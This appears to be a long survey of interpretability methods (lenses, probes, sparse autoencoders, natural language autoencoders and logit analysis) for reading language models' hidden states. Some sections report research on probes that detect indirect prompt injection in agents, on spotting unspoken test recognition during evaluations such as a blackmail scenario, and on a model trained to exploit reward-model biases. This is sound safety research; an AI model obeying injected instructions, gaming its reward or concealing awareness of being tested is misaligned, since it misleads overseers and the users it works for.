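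A list of words also doesn't show how the words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about how many legs a spider has or from a story about eight spiders. The length of the list doesn't show how many ideas the model holds, either. Gurnee and colleagues found about 25 active J-lens vectors at a typical position in Claude's middle layers. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues suspect that this figure overstates the number of ideas, because several tokens may describe one object or scene. Later tests by Gurnee and colleagues support them. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were visible at once.

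The lens's readings of the early layers may be noisy because Claude has not yet formed ideas that it could put into words, or because the lens fails to read them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change without using the lens by blending the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something therefore changes in Claude at the depth where the readings become coherent, but the early layers could still contain ideas in a form that the lens misses.

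Results from the open models make that second explanation more plausible. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the lens's linear approximation was least accurate in the early layers. In Gemma, "Texas" was among the top five words at "Dallas" from layer 6 of 34, well inside the first third.

A lens also depends on the text used to fit it. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens beat the other two lenses when fitted on as few as ten passages, and that restricting the passages or skipping certain positions brought no meaningful improvement. Those variations narrowed a general sample of text, so they don't show how a lens fitted only on computer code, for example, would behave. Huang and Wang had to change the averaging for images because image tokens often far outnumber text tokens and would otherwise have dominated the result.

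Averaging works badly for words with many meanings. In Gemma's antonym and translation tasks, words with more dictionary senses ranked lower in the J-lens reading at their own position. "Flat", for example, has 24 senses in the lexical database WordNet, while "decorative" has one. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that an average over many texts keeps only a word's consistent effects, which would explain why swaps worked for countries and failed for antonyms. Copying whole hidden states had a high success rate, which shows that the hidden states still contained the information.

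Some information that affects the output may never appear in the lists. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal width and asked it to continue them. It broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires some record of their length, but the J-lens showed essentially no numbers. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readings and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The researchers recommend the lens for safety audits, where they have used it to look for unspoken signs that Claude recognises a test, but they don't consider it sufficient on its own, because a harmful behaviour that training had made automatic might not appear in the lists.

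## The view that trained decoders can recover what hidden states represent

A lens can express a hidden state only as words from the model's vocabulary, which may be why the J-lens missed Claude's record of line lengths. Researchers can use a trained decoder to look for information in other forms, because they fit it to examples of whatever they want to find.

The simplest decoders, probes, return a score for one property. Sparse autoencoders return a list of features, and the newest decoders write paragraphs. Researchers who favour trained decoders argue that if one gives correct answers about new text, it must get them from the hidden states. The main objection is that a decoder is also a trained model, so it may have learned to produce the answer itself rather than read it from the hidden states.

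### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama's hidden state at "the" in "Miles Davis plays the" records that the sentence is about music. She collects several thousand sentences, labels each one 1 for music or 0 for anything else, and saves the hidden state $x$ at the last position after some layer. The usual probe is a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

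Here $w$ holds 4,096 learned weights, $b$ is a learned number and $p$ is the estimated probability that the sentence is about music. If $w \cdot x + b$ is 2, then $p$ is 0.88. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy over $N$ labelled examples:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels, even random ones, on up to about 4,000 sentences, so researchers have to test it on sentences it was not trained on. A random split may not be strict enough. For example, if a probe is meant to detect sentences about music and every music sentence in the dataset names a person, the probe can learn to detect names and still do well on the test sentences. Holding out whole topics or sentence patterns makes such shortcuts easier to catch.

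She also has to choose a layer. Llama has 33 hidden states at each position, so she can train 33 probes. She should use one held-out set to pick the best probe and another to measure the score she reports, because the highest of 33 scores on a single set is likely to be partly luck.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued many kinds of information present in hidden states. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of probing's success came from the probes themselves. They studied ELMo, a recurrent language model, and trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

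Hewitt and Liang created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
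|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags but 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Hewitt and Liang recommend simpler probes and found that dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably help.

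Accuracy and selectivity also ranked the layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 compared with 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because the word is easier to identify there and match to its usual tag.

Later work questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the task removes ambiguity. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model, so this accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic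 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the hidden states. This measure penalises complicated probes, so they don't need to be tuned for selectivity.

Low selectivity is still a useful warning that a probe can memorise, but a highly selective probe may also be using a shortcut, because even a simple probe can detect names instead of music.

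### A probe for hidden instructions

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email and web search. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a tool returns. Dong and colleagues used simple probes and a strict split to test whether an agent's hidden states record the presence of such instructions, whether or not the agent obeys them.

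The researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, and combined four task environments, four system prompts and six attacks. One attack did not apply to one environment, which left 92 settings. They tested eight open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. They saved the hidden state just after the marker that opens each of the agent's turns. They labelled it positive if the latest tool result contained an attack, and trained a separate linear probe for each layer.

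The training data came from eight settings, covering two environments, two attacks and two system prompts. The strictest test used 16 settings in which the environment, attack and system prompt were all new. For GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, there were 25,271 training examples and 22,691 test examples, of which 24.5 per cent were positive.

Dong and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the strict test, the best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979, while random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59.

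The best scores are somewhat inflated because Dong and colleagues chose each model's layer by its result on the strict test itself. The effect is probably small, since neighbouring layers usually carried the signal too. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. A classifier trained only on the words would be harder to beat, because injected instructions often have recognisable wording.

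### Whether the probe survives a change of topic, format or model

The strict test already changes the topic and the system prompt. On this test, a GLM-5.2 probe trained on a single setting scored 0.944, close to the 0.949 scored by the probe trained on all eight. The Qwen3-8B probe scored 0.965 on about 15,000 examples from two other benchmarks. When Dong and colleagues translated AgentDojo into Chinese, a probe trained on English scored 0.940 on the Chinese version, and one trained on Chinese scored 0.953 on the English version.

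Transfer depended on the amount of training data. With small training sets, scores on the training examples rose quickly while scores on the strict test lagged, which suggests that the probes were using shortcuts. The gap narrowed as the sets grew. In the two models tested, the signal was also weaker after the agent had written its tool call.

A probe's weights don't transfer directly to another model, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different width. Dong and colleagues instead ran Qwen3-8B on text that other models had read and written as agents, then applied Qwen3-8B's probe to the resulting hidden states. This probe detected attacks about as well as each model's own probe, so a small open model might be able to monitor a closed one. But the result also weakens the probes as evidence about each model, since the signs of an attack are in the text and a different model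 can detect them.

They also had a language model rewrite the injected text repeatedly until the agent obeyed it. Without retraining, the probes scored 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B on these attacks. The search selected text for fooling the agent, not for evading the probe, so an attacker who targets the probe might do better.

Despite the high scores, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 47.2 per cent of the time on a set of difficult settings. Inserting a short warning into the model's reasoning whenever the probe detected an attack reduced the rate to 2.9 per cent.

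### What the injection probe detects

An accurate probe shows that something in the hidden state predicts an attack, but the probe might respond to commands in general, suspicious wording or an actual assessment of risk. Dong and colleagues compared 128 candidate explanations, including 32 that had nothing to do with prompt injection. For each one, they started the model's reasoning with a question offering the explanation and its opposite as options A and B. They asked it in both orders and averaged the probabilities for the explanation:

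$$s_c(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P_{\text{base}}(\mathrm{A} \mid x, c) + P_{\text{swap}}(\mathrm{B} \mid x, c)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the example and $c$ the explanation. They then gave each explanation a score:

$$B_c = \sqrt{\alpha_c\, \gamma_c}, \qquad \gamma_c = \max\{0,\ 2(\mathrm{AUROC}_c - 0.5)\}$$

The first factor, $\alpha_c$, is the size of the rank correlation between the model's answers and the probe's scores. The second measures how well the answers predict an attack. A correlation of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.9 would give a score of about 0.63.

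For Qwen3-8B, the best explanation was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond", with a score of 0.613. For Kimi-K3, it was the risk of following embedded instructions instead of the user's task, at 0.706. The plain statement that a prompt-injection risk was present never came first and ranked as low as 87th, but the ranks make the differences in score look larger than they are. In Gemma-4-31B, the statement in 87th place scored 0.464, compared with 0.668 for the best.

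This method narrows down what the probe might be reading but does not identify it. If a model agrees with a statement mainly when an attack is present, its answers will correlate with any accurate probe, whatever that probe detects. The question may also prompt the model to look for something it had not considered. In Qwen3.5-9B, the best probe read layer 2 of 32, but the best explanation was that the input was trying to make the model leak its instructions. A layer that early seems more likely to contain cues from the wording than a judgement about the attacker's aim.

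### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only the property that its labels describe, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features from unlabelled hidden states. A feature here is a direction in the hidden state that ideally corresponds to one property a person can name, such as "jazz musician". SAEs rely on the superposition hypothesis that a model can represent more features than its hidden state has dimensions if only a few are active at once.

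The encoder turns a hidden state $x$ into a longer list of activations $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = z W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is the amount of it in the hidden state. If feature 7 has an activation of 3, feature 90 has an activation of 1 and the rest are zero, the reconstruction is three times row 7 plus row 90 plus the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises

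$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\big]$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the activations multiplied by $\lambda$, keeps most of them at zero. Some newer versions drop this penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

The result is a set of numbered, unnamed directions. To name one, a researcher or another language model reads the passages where it is most active and guesses what they have in common.

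### Released autoencoders and what they leave out

Training these decoders takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use published sets. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the set Google released for Gemma 3, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a set for instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and compares it with the others.

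| Set | Models | Signals decoded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention and feed-forward outputs |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 family | Residual stream, attention and feed-forward outputs |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Residual stream, attention and feed-forward outputs |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream |
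| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 models | Residual stream, attention and feed-forward outputs |

All five sets cover every layer. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, however, the Google DeepMind team says it has deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

The features of a sparse autoencoder don't add up to the whole hidden state. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much of the variance in hidden states published autoencoders fail to reconstruct on Wikipedia text. The missing share was 32 to 42 per cent for Llama Scope at layers 6, 16 and 27, and 12 to 23 per cent for three Gemma Scope autoencoders at layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B. At layer 16 of Llama, increasing the number of features from 32,000 to 128,000 reduced the missing share only from 37 to 32 per cent.

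A list of Llama's active features can omit about a third of the variance in its hidden states. Variance doesn't measure how much the omitted part affects the output, which could be a great deal or hardly at all.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

An SAE could also find interpretable features that don't come from anything the language model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the hidden states of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of the same models with their weights replaced by random numbers.

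Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features from each SAE. They then showed it each label alongside passages with some tokens marked, and asked whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. A good label should let the model answer correctly. For Pythia 6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when a token got a new random embedding every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models.

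A random network can produce readable features because it preserves information about its input. If "trumpet" always has the same embedding, the network tends to produce similar hidden states for it, and an SAE can find a "trumpet" feature in them. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features from trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers. Average interpretability scores did not reflect this difference.

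*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on randomised models reconstructed hidden states well, but their features were less similar to those of other SAEs than features from trained models were. So SAEs pick up some of what a model has learned, even if the usual scores do not measure it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). One version fixed the feature directions at random values, and another did the same with the encoder weights, which determine when each feature is active. A third let the directions change during training but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

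| Test | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36 per cent of a direction's squared length free to change, which allows a lot of learning. Even so, good results on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

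Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, rising to nearly all when every feature was equally common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct hidden states well without recovering the right features, though these percentages may not carry over to a real model because the artificial features pointed in random directions.

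The features an SAE learns also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the hidden state rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

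### Decoders that write sentences

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to describe a hidden state. For example, a researcher takes the hidden state at the token "Davis" and inserts it into a separate prompt that asks for a description. The model then continues the prompt as if it had processed the inserted information. Later methods train the model to answer questions about hidden states, but the training data only covers cases where researchers already know the answer.

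Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the need for known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a hidden state into text and then tries to rebuild the hidden state from the text alone. The first part, the verbaliser, is a copy of the language model. It receives the hidden state in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second part, the reconstructor, is a copy of the model's layers up to the one being studied. It reads the description and converts its own final hidden state into an estimate of the original. If $t$ is the description, training minimises

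$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathrm{AV}(x)}\big[\lVert x - \mathrm{AR}(t) \rVert^2\big]$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser cannot, because sampled words provide no gradient to follow. It learns by reinforcement instead. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, each with the reward

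$$r(x, t) = -\lVert x - \mathrm{AR}(t) \rVert^2$$

and training makes the better ones more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rescale this reward and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense. Both parts of the NLA are therefore first trained on passages and their summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage. At this stage, the NLA usually explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the hidden states. Reinforcement learning raises this to 60 to 80 per cent.

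### Evaluations of natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models and tested whether the descriptions included information they expected the hidden states to contain. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

They also changed hidden states by editing descriptions. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", along with related words, passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the hidden state. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in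 descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, which made Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often. The second test is better evidence because the edited text did not name the new answer.

In a larger evaluation, researchers looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They used the NLA to describe 50 randomly chosen tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned being tested. They counted 4 per cent of ordinary coding transcripts, and more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in its own text. But in a blackmail scenario, the NLA descriptions contained fewer signs of test recognition than Opus 4.6's written reasoning, partly because the 50 tokens could miss the passage where it mentioned the test.

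The objection that the decoder supplies the answer is most serious for NLAs, because the verbaliser is a full language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer more than the hidden state contains. They used an NLA to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward model. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about these biases. The verbaliser started as a copy of that model, so it could already have known about the study. However, descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which suggests that the hidden states also affected the descriptions.

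### False statements in generated descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent test published on the Alignment Forum, found that 64 per cent of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 about themes were true, compared with 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details.

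One reply is that the reconstruction test should expose false descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this, since deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. They also tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which made reconstruction only slightly worse.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this reply more severely on Qwen2.5-7B. It compared an NLA trained in the usual way with one trained from descriptions that Claude had been asked to make false. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new passages.

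| Starting descriptions | Variance explained after first stage | Variance explained at the end | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 70% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 33% | 68% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed hidden states almost equally well, although nearly all of the second one's claims were false. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of true claims in the ordinary NLA's output from 21 to 7.6 per cent.

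This may be partly because descriptions usually end by quoting the current token, and Claude nearly always quoted it correctly even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA trained only on these closing paragraphs explained 67 per cent of the variance, so much of the score may come from information the reader already has. These results come from one small, older model and 20,000 documents, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims despite explaining less of the variance (61 per cent). Still, a good reconstruction score is not enough to make a description trustworthy.

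Training removed some irrelevant material. A sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, added to every starting description, disappeared within 100 training steps. It took up space without helping to distinguish one hidden state from another.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and then checking them with another method. They did this when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. Russian came up in the descriptions well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had translated questions but untranslated answers. They later found such examples in the training data. Most users of open-weight models cannot search the training data this way because it is unpublished.

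Anthropic has released its training code and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for several open models. ToolHunter's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a software directory entry, lists eight versions across the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 families. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement-learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each description, so researchers can describe only selected positions in a long transcript. A linear probe can score every token with almost no extra computation.

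## The view that output logits are evidence in their own right

Each logit corresponds to a token in the vocabulary, and together the logits set the probability of every possible next token. They can therefore be interpreted without a lens or trained decoder, which might misinterpret a hidden state. Researchers who treat logits as evidence in their own right argue that the full list shows which alternatives came close and how clearly the model preferred its answer. The list can also reveal a good deal about the input.

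### Alternatives, margins and entropy

Suppose Llama 3.1 8B continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", and only three tokens have a noticeable chance. If "trumpet", "piano" and "drums" have logits of 18, 16 and 15, their probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The logits show something the text doesn't, which is that "piano" came second, 2 logits and 0.73 in probability behind "trumpet".

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

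$$H(p) = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t)$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely. Here it is 0.76 bits. Margin and entropy can both rise at once, even though a larger margin suggests more certainty and higher entropy suggests less. If the 0.16 probability not assigned to "trumpet" were spread evenly across 1,000 tokens, the margin in probability would grow to 0.84 and the entropy would rise to about 2.2 bits.

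For longer answers, a researcher has to combine the values from many tokens. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) computes six summary scores, including the highest entropy at any token, the average entropy over the first 20 tokens and the average margin. One very uncertain token may barely change the average over a long answer, and the maximum may come from a harmless choice of wording. In an example from *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a model starts a sentence with "At", which has a probability of only 0.252, but "After" (0.222) or "Now" (0.173) might have begun an equally good sentence.

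Logit differences avoid some of these problems by comparing two chosen tokens. The gap between two logits equals the gap between their log-probabilities, so it gives the log-odds of one token against the other:

$$\log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = z_a - z_b$$

This difference doesn't depend on any third token, whereas the probability of "trumpet" can fall simply because "saxophone" has become more likely.

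Converting logits to log-probabilities removes only their overall level, which has no effect on the output but can mislead someone who looks at a single raw logit. For example, a component that adds 5 to the logit of "trumpet" does not make "trumpet" more likely if it also adds 5 to every other logit.

### Recovering the final hidden state from logits

Llama's 128,256 logits all come from the 4,096 numbers in the final normalised hidden state. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) proves that such logits can vary in at most as many independent directions as the hidden state has numbers. A researcher who knows the unembedding matrix can therefore recover the hidden state from the logits.

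Let $h$ be the final normalised hidden state and $w_t$ the column of the unembedding matrix for token $t$. If she picks a reference token $r$ and subtracts its log-probability from the others, the unknown amount that separates log-probabilities from logits cancels out:

$$\log p(t) - \log p(r) = h \cdot (w_t - w_r)$$

Each additional token gives one linear equation, so 4,096 tokens plus the reference are enough to solve for $h$ if the equations are linearly independent.

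For example, suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and the columns for "trumpet", "piano" and "guitar" are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 1). If the log-probabilities of "trumpet" and "piano" exceed that of "guitar" by 3 and 2, then $2h_1 = 3$ and $h_1 + h_2 = 2$, so the hidden state is (1.5, 0.5).

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, prove that outsiders who don't know the unembedding matrix can recover the hidden state only up to an unknown linear transformation. They used 100 more tokens than the minimum and chose them at random, probably because some columns are nearly combinations of others. The extra tokens would also help average out rounding errors.

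Full logits contain the same information as the final hidden state, which anyone with local weights can record directly rather than reconstruct from the logits. A linear probe on one can be rewritten as a linear probe on the other, so finding a property in both does not count as two independent findings.

Nazir and colleagues trained a second language model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the log-probabilities of another model's reply. For Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 24 per cent of test prompts exactly from a single generated token and 51 per cent from 64 tokens. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 33 per cent from 32 tokens. The second model had also learned what prompts usually look like, so it may have guessed some of the words.

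Logits are much less informative about how the model computed the final hidden state. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built a small network with one feed-forward block before the final normalisation. In that example, 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one of the block's matrices could change without affecting any output, because the network never used them on its inputs.

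### What Apple's researchers read from the logits

Full logits contain the information in the final hidden state, but the few highest logits might contain only the answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple tested this in *What do your logits know?* (2026) with three vision-language models, which take images as well as text: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-7B. They showed each model an image and asked it to say in one word whether the image contained a certain object, such as a blue cylinder.

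The researchers used 2,400 computer-generated scenes from CLEVR, each with three to ten simple objects, and everyday photographs from MSCOCO. They also made noisy and blurred copies, which tended to change the models' answers from "yes" to "no".

Fedzechkina and colleagues then trained probes, mostly linear ones, to predict properties of the image from signals at the first generated token. All copies of an image stayed in the same part of the data, so the probes could not succeed by memorising images. The signals were:

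- the hidden state from whichever layer worked best;
- the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, called a trajectory;
- the final logits of between two and several hundred tokens.

The researchers chose the tokens for the last signal by the highest logit each reached anywhere in the training data, so a probe received the same tokens for every image. To imitate a commercial API, they also hid all but the 20 highest logits for each query and replaced the missing values with the lowest visible one.

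The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on CLEVR. The target is the object in the question. Lower numbers are better in the two error columns, and the other columns show accuracy.

| Signal | Noise level (error) | Noise type | Target colour | Target size | Number of other objects (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
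| Tuned-lens trajectory | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Top two logits | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| All spellings of "yes" and "no" | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| As many logits as layers | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Twice as many logits as layers | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Only the top 20 visible | 0.08–0.09 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.37–0.48 | 0.63–0.67 | 1.55–1.67 |

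Using the top two logits, the probe predicted the target's colour hardly better than chance. Using about as many logits as the model has layers (roughly 30 to 40), it did almost as well as with the best hidden state. With only the top 20 logits, its accuracy was between 0.37 and 0.48, depending on how many tokens it covered.

If the number of logits used is twice the number of layers, they provide as many numbers as the tuned-lens trajectory. These logits were better than the trajectory for colour, equal for size and worse for counting the other objects. The trajectory requires access to every layer, while some APIs provide the top logits as log-probabilities.

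The results of Fedzechkina and colleagues don't support their claim that even the top two logits predict the level and type of noise with high accuracy. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe given just those two logits reduced the error on noise level only from 1.00 to 0.78 and identified the noise type 37 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. For the other two models, it identified the type about half the time. The probe predicted noise much better when it also had the logits for other spellings, such as "Yes" and "NO".

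The photographs gave similar results. When the question was about something else, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's best hidden state could tell with 0.94 accuracy whether a person was present. Accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, with the top two logits, and 0.92 with 13 times as many logits as the model has layers. When only the top 20 logits were visible, accuracy was at most 0.58.

Some of the information about the target could come from the question, since most CLEVR questions described it with at least one adjective. The researchers therefore scored mentioned and unmentioned properties separately. Mentioned properties were easier to predict, but the probes also predicted unmentioned ones accurately from half as many logits as the model has layers.

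This is good evidence that the output preserves details unrelated to the question, which matters for privacy. In tests on two properties, the probes beat chance after training on as few as 100 queries. The same result is much weaker evidence about why the model answered "yes". Later layers might use a colour decodable from a middle hidden state, but no layer comes after the logits, so a high score for "blue" could affect the reply only by competing with "yes" and "no" for probability.

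### Direct logit attribution

Logits can also help a researcher ask which components favoured an answer. Direct logit attribution takes the 1,057 vectors that add up to Llama's last hidden state before normalisation and calculates how much each vector $c_k$ adds to the difference between two logits:

$$z_a - z_b = \sum_k \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = \frac{c_k \odot \gamma}{\rho} \cdot (w_a - w_b)$$

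Here $\gamma$ holds the learned constants of the final normalisation, and $\rho$ is the root mean square of the whole hidden state. To make the contributions add up, the method fixes $\rho$ at its value from the run, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does for a similar normalisation.

Suppose a researcher splits the logit difference between "trumpet" and "piano" into four parts. The embedding adds 0.2, the attention heads add 1.5, the feed-forward networks in the first 16 layers subtract 0.6, and those in the last 16 add 0.9. The total is 2.0, so "trumpet" is $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times as likely as "piano". The breakdown shows that the attention heads contributed the most and that the early feed-forward networks pushed the output towards "piano".

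Keeping $\rho$ fixed can hide a component's effect. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4), both learned constants equal 1, and $w_a - w_b$ is (1, 0). The root mean square is 3.54, so the logit difference is 3/3.54, or 0.85. A component that supplied (0, 4) gets an attribution of zero, even though it made the model less certain by making the vector longer. Without it, the hidden state would be (3, 0), the root mean square would fall to 2.12 and the logit difference would rise to 1.41.

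In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in GPT-2 Small by subtracting each head's output just before the final normalisation and letting the normalisation adjust. Direct logit attribution differed from the measured effect by an average of 49 per cent of that effect's typical size. The error fell to zero in a version of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation. That version predicted text almost as well, but it is a different model, so its attributions don't necessarily apply to the original.

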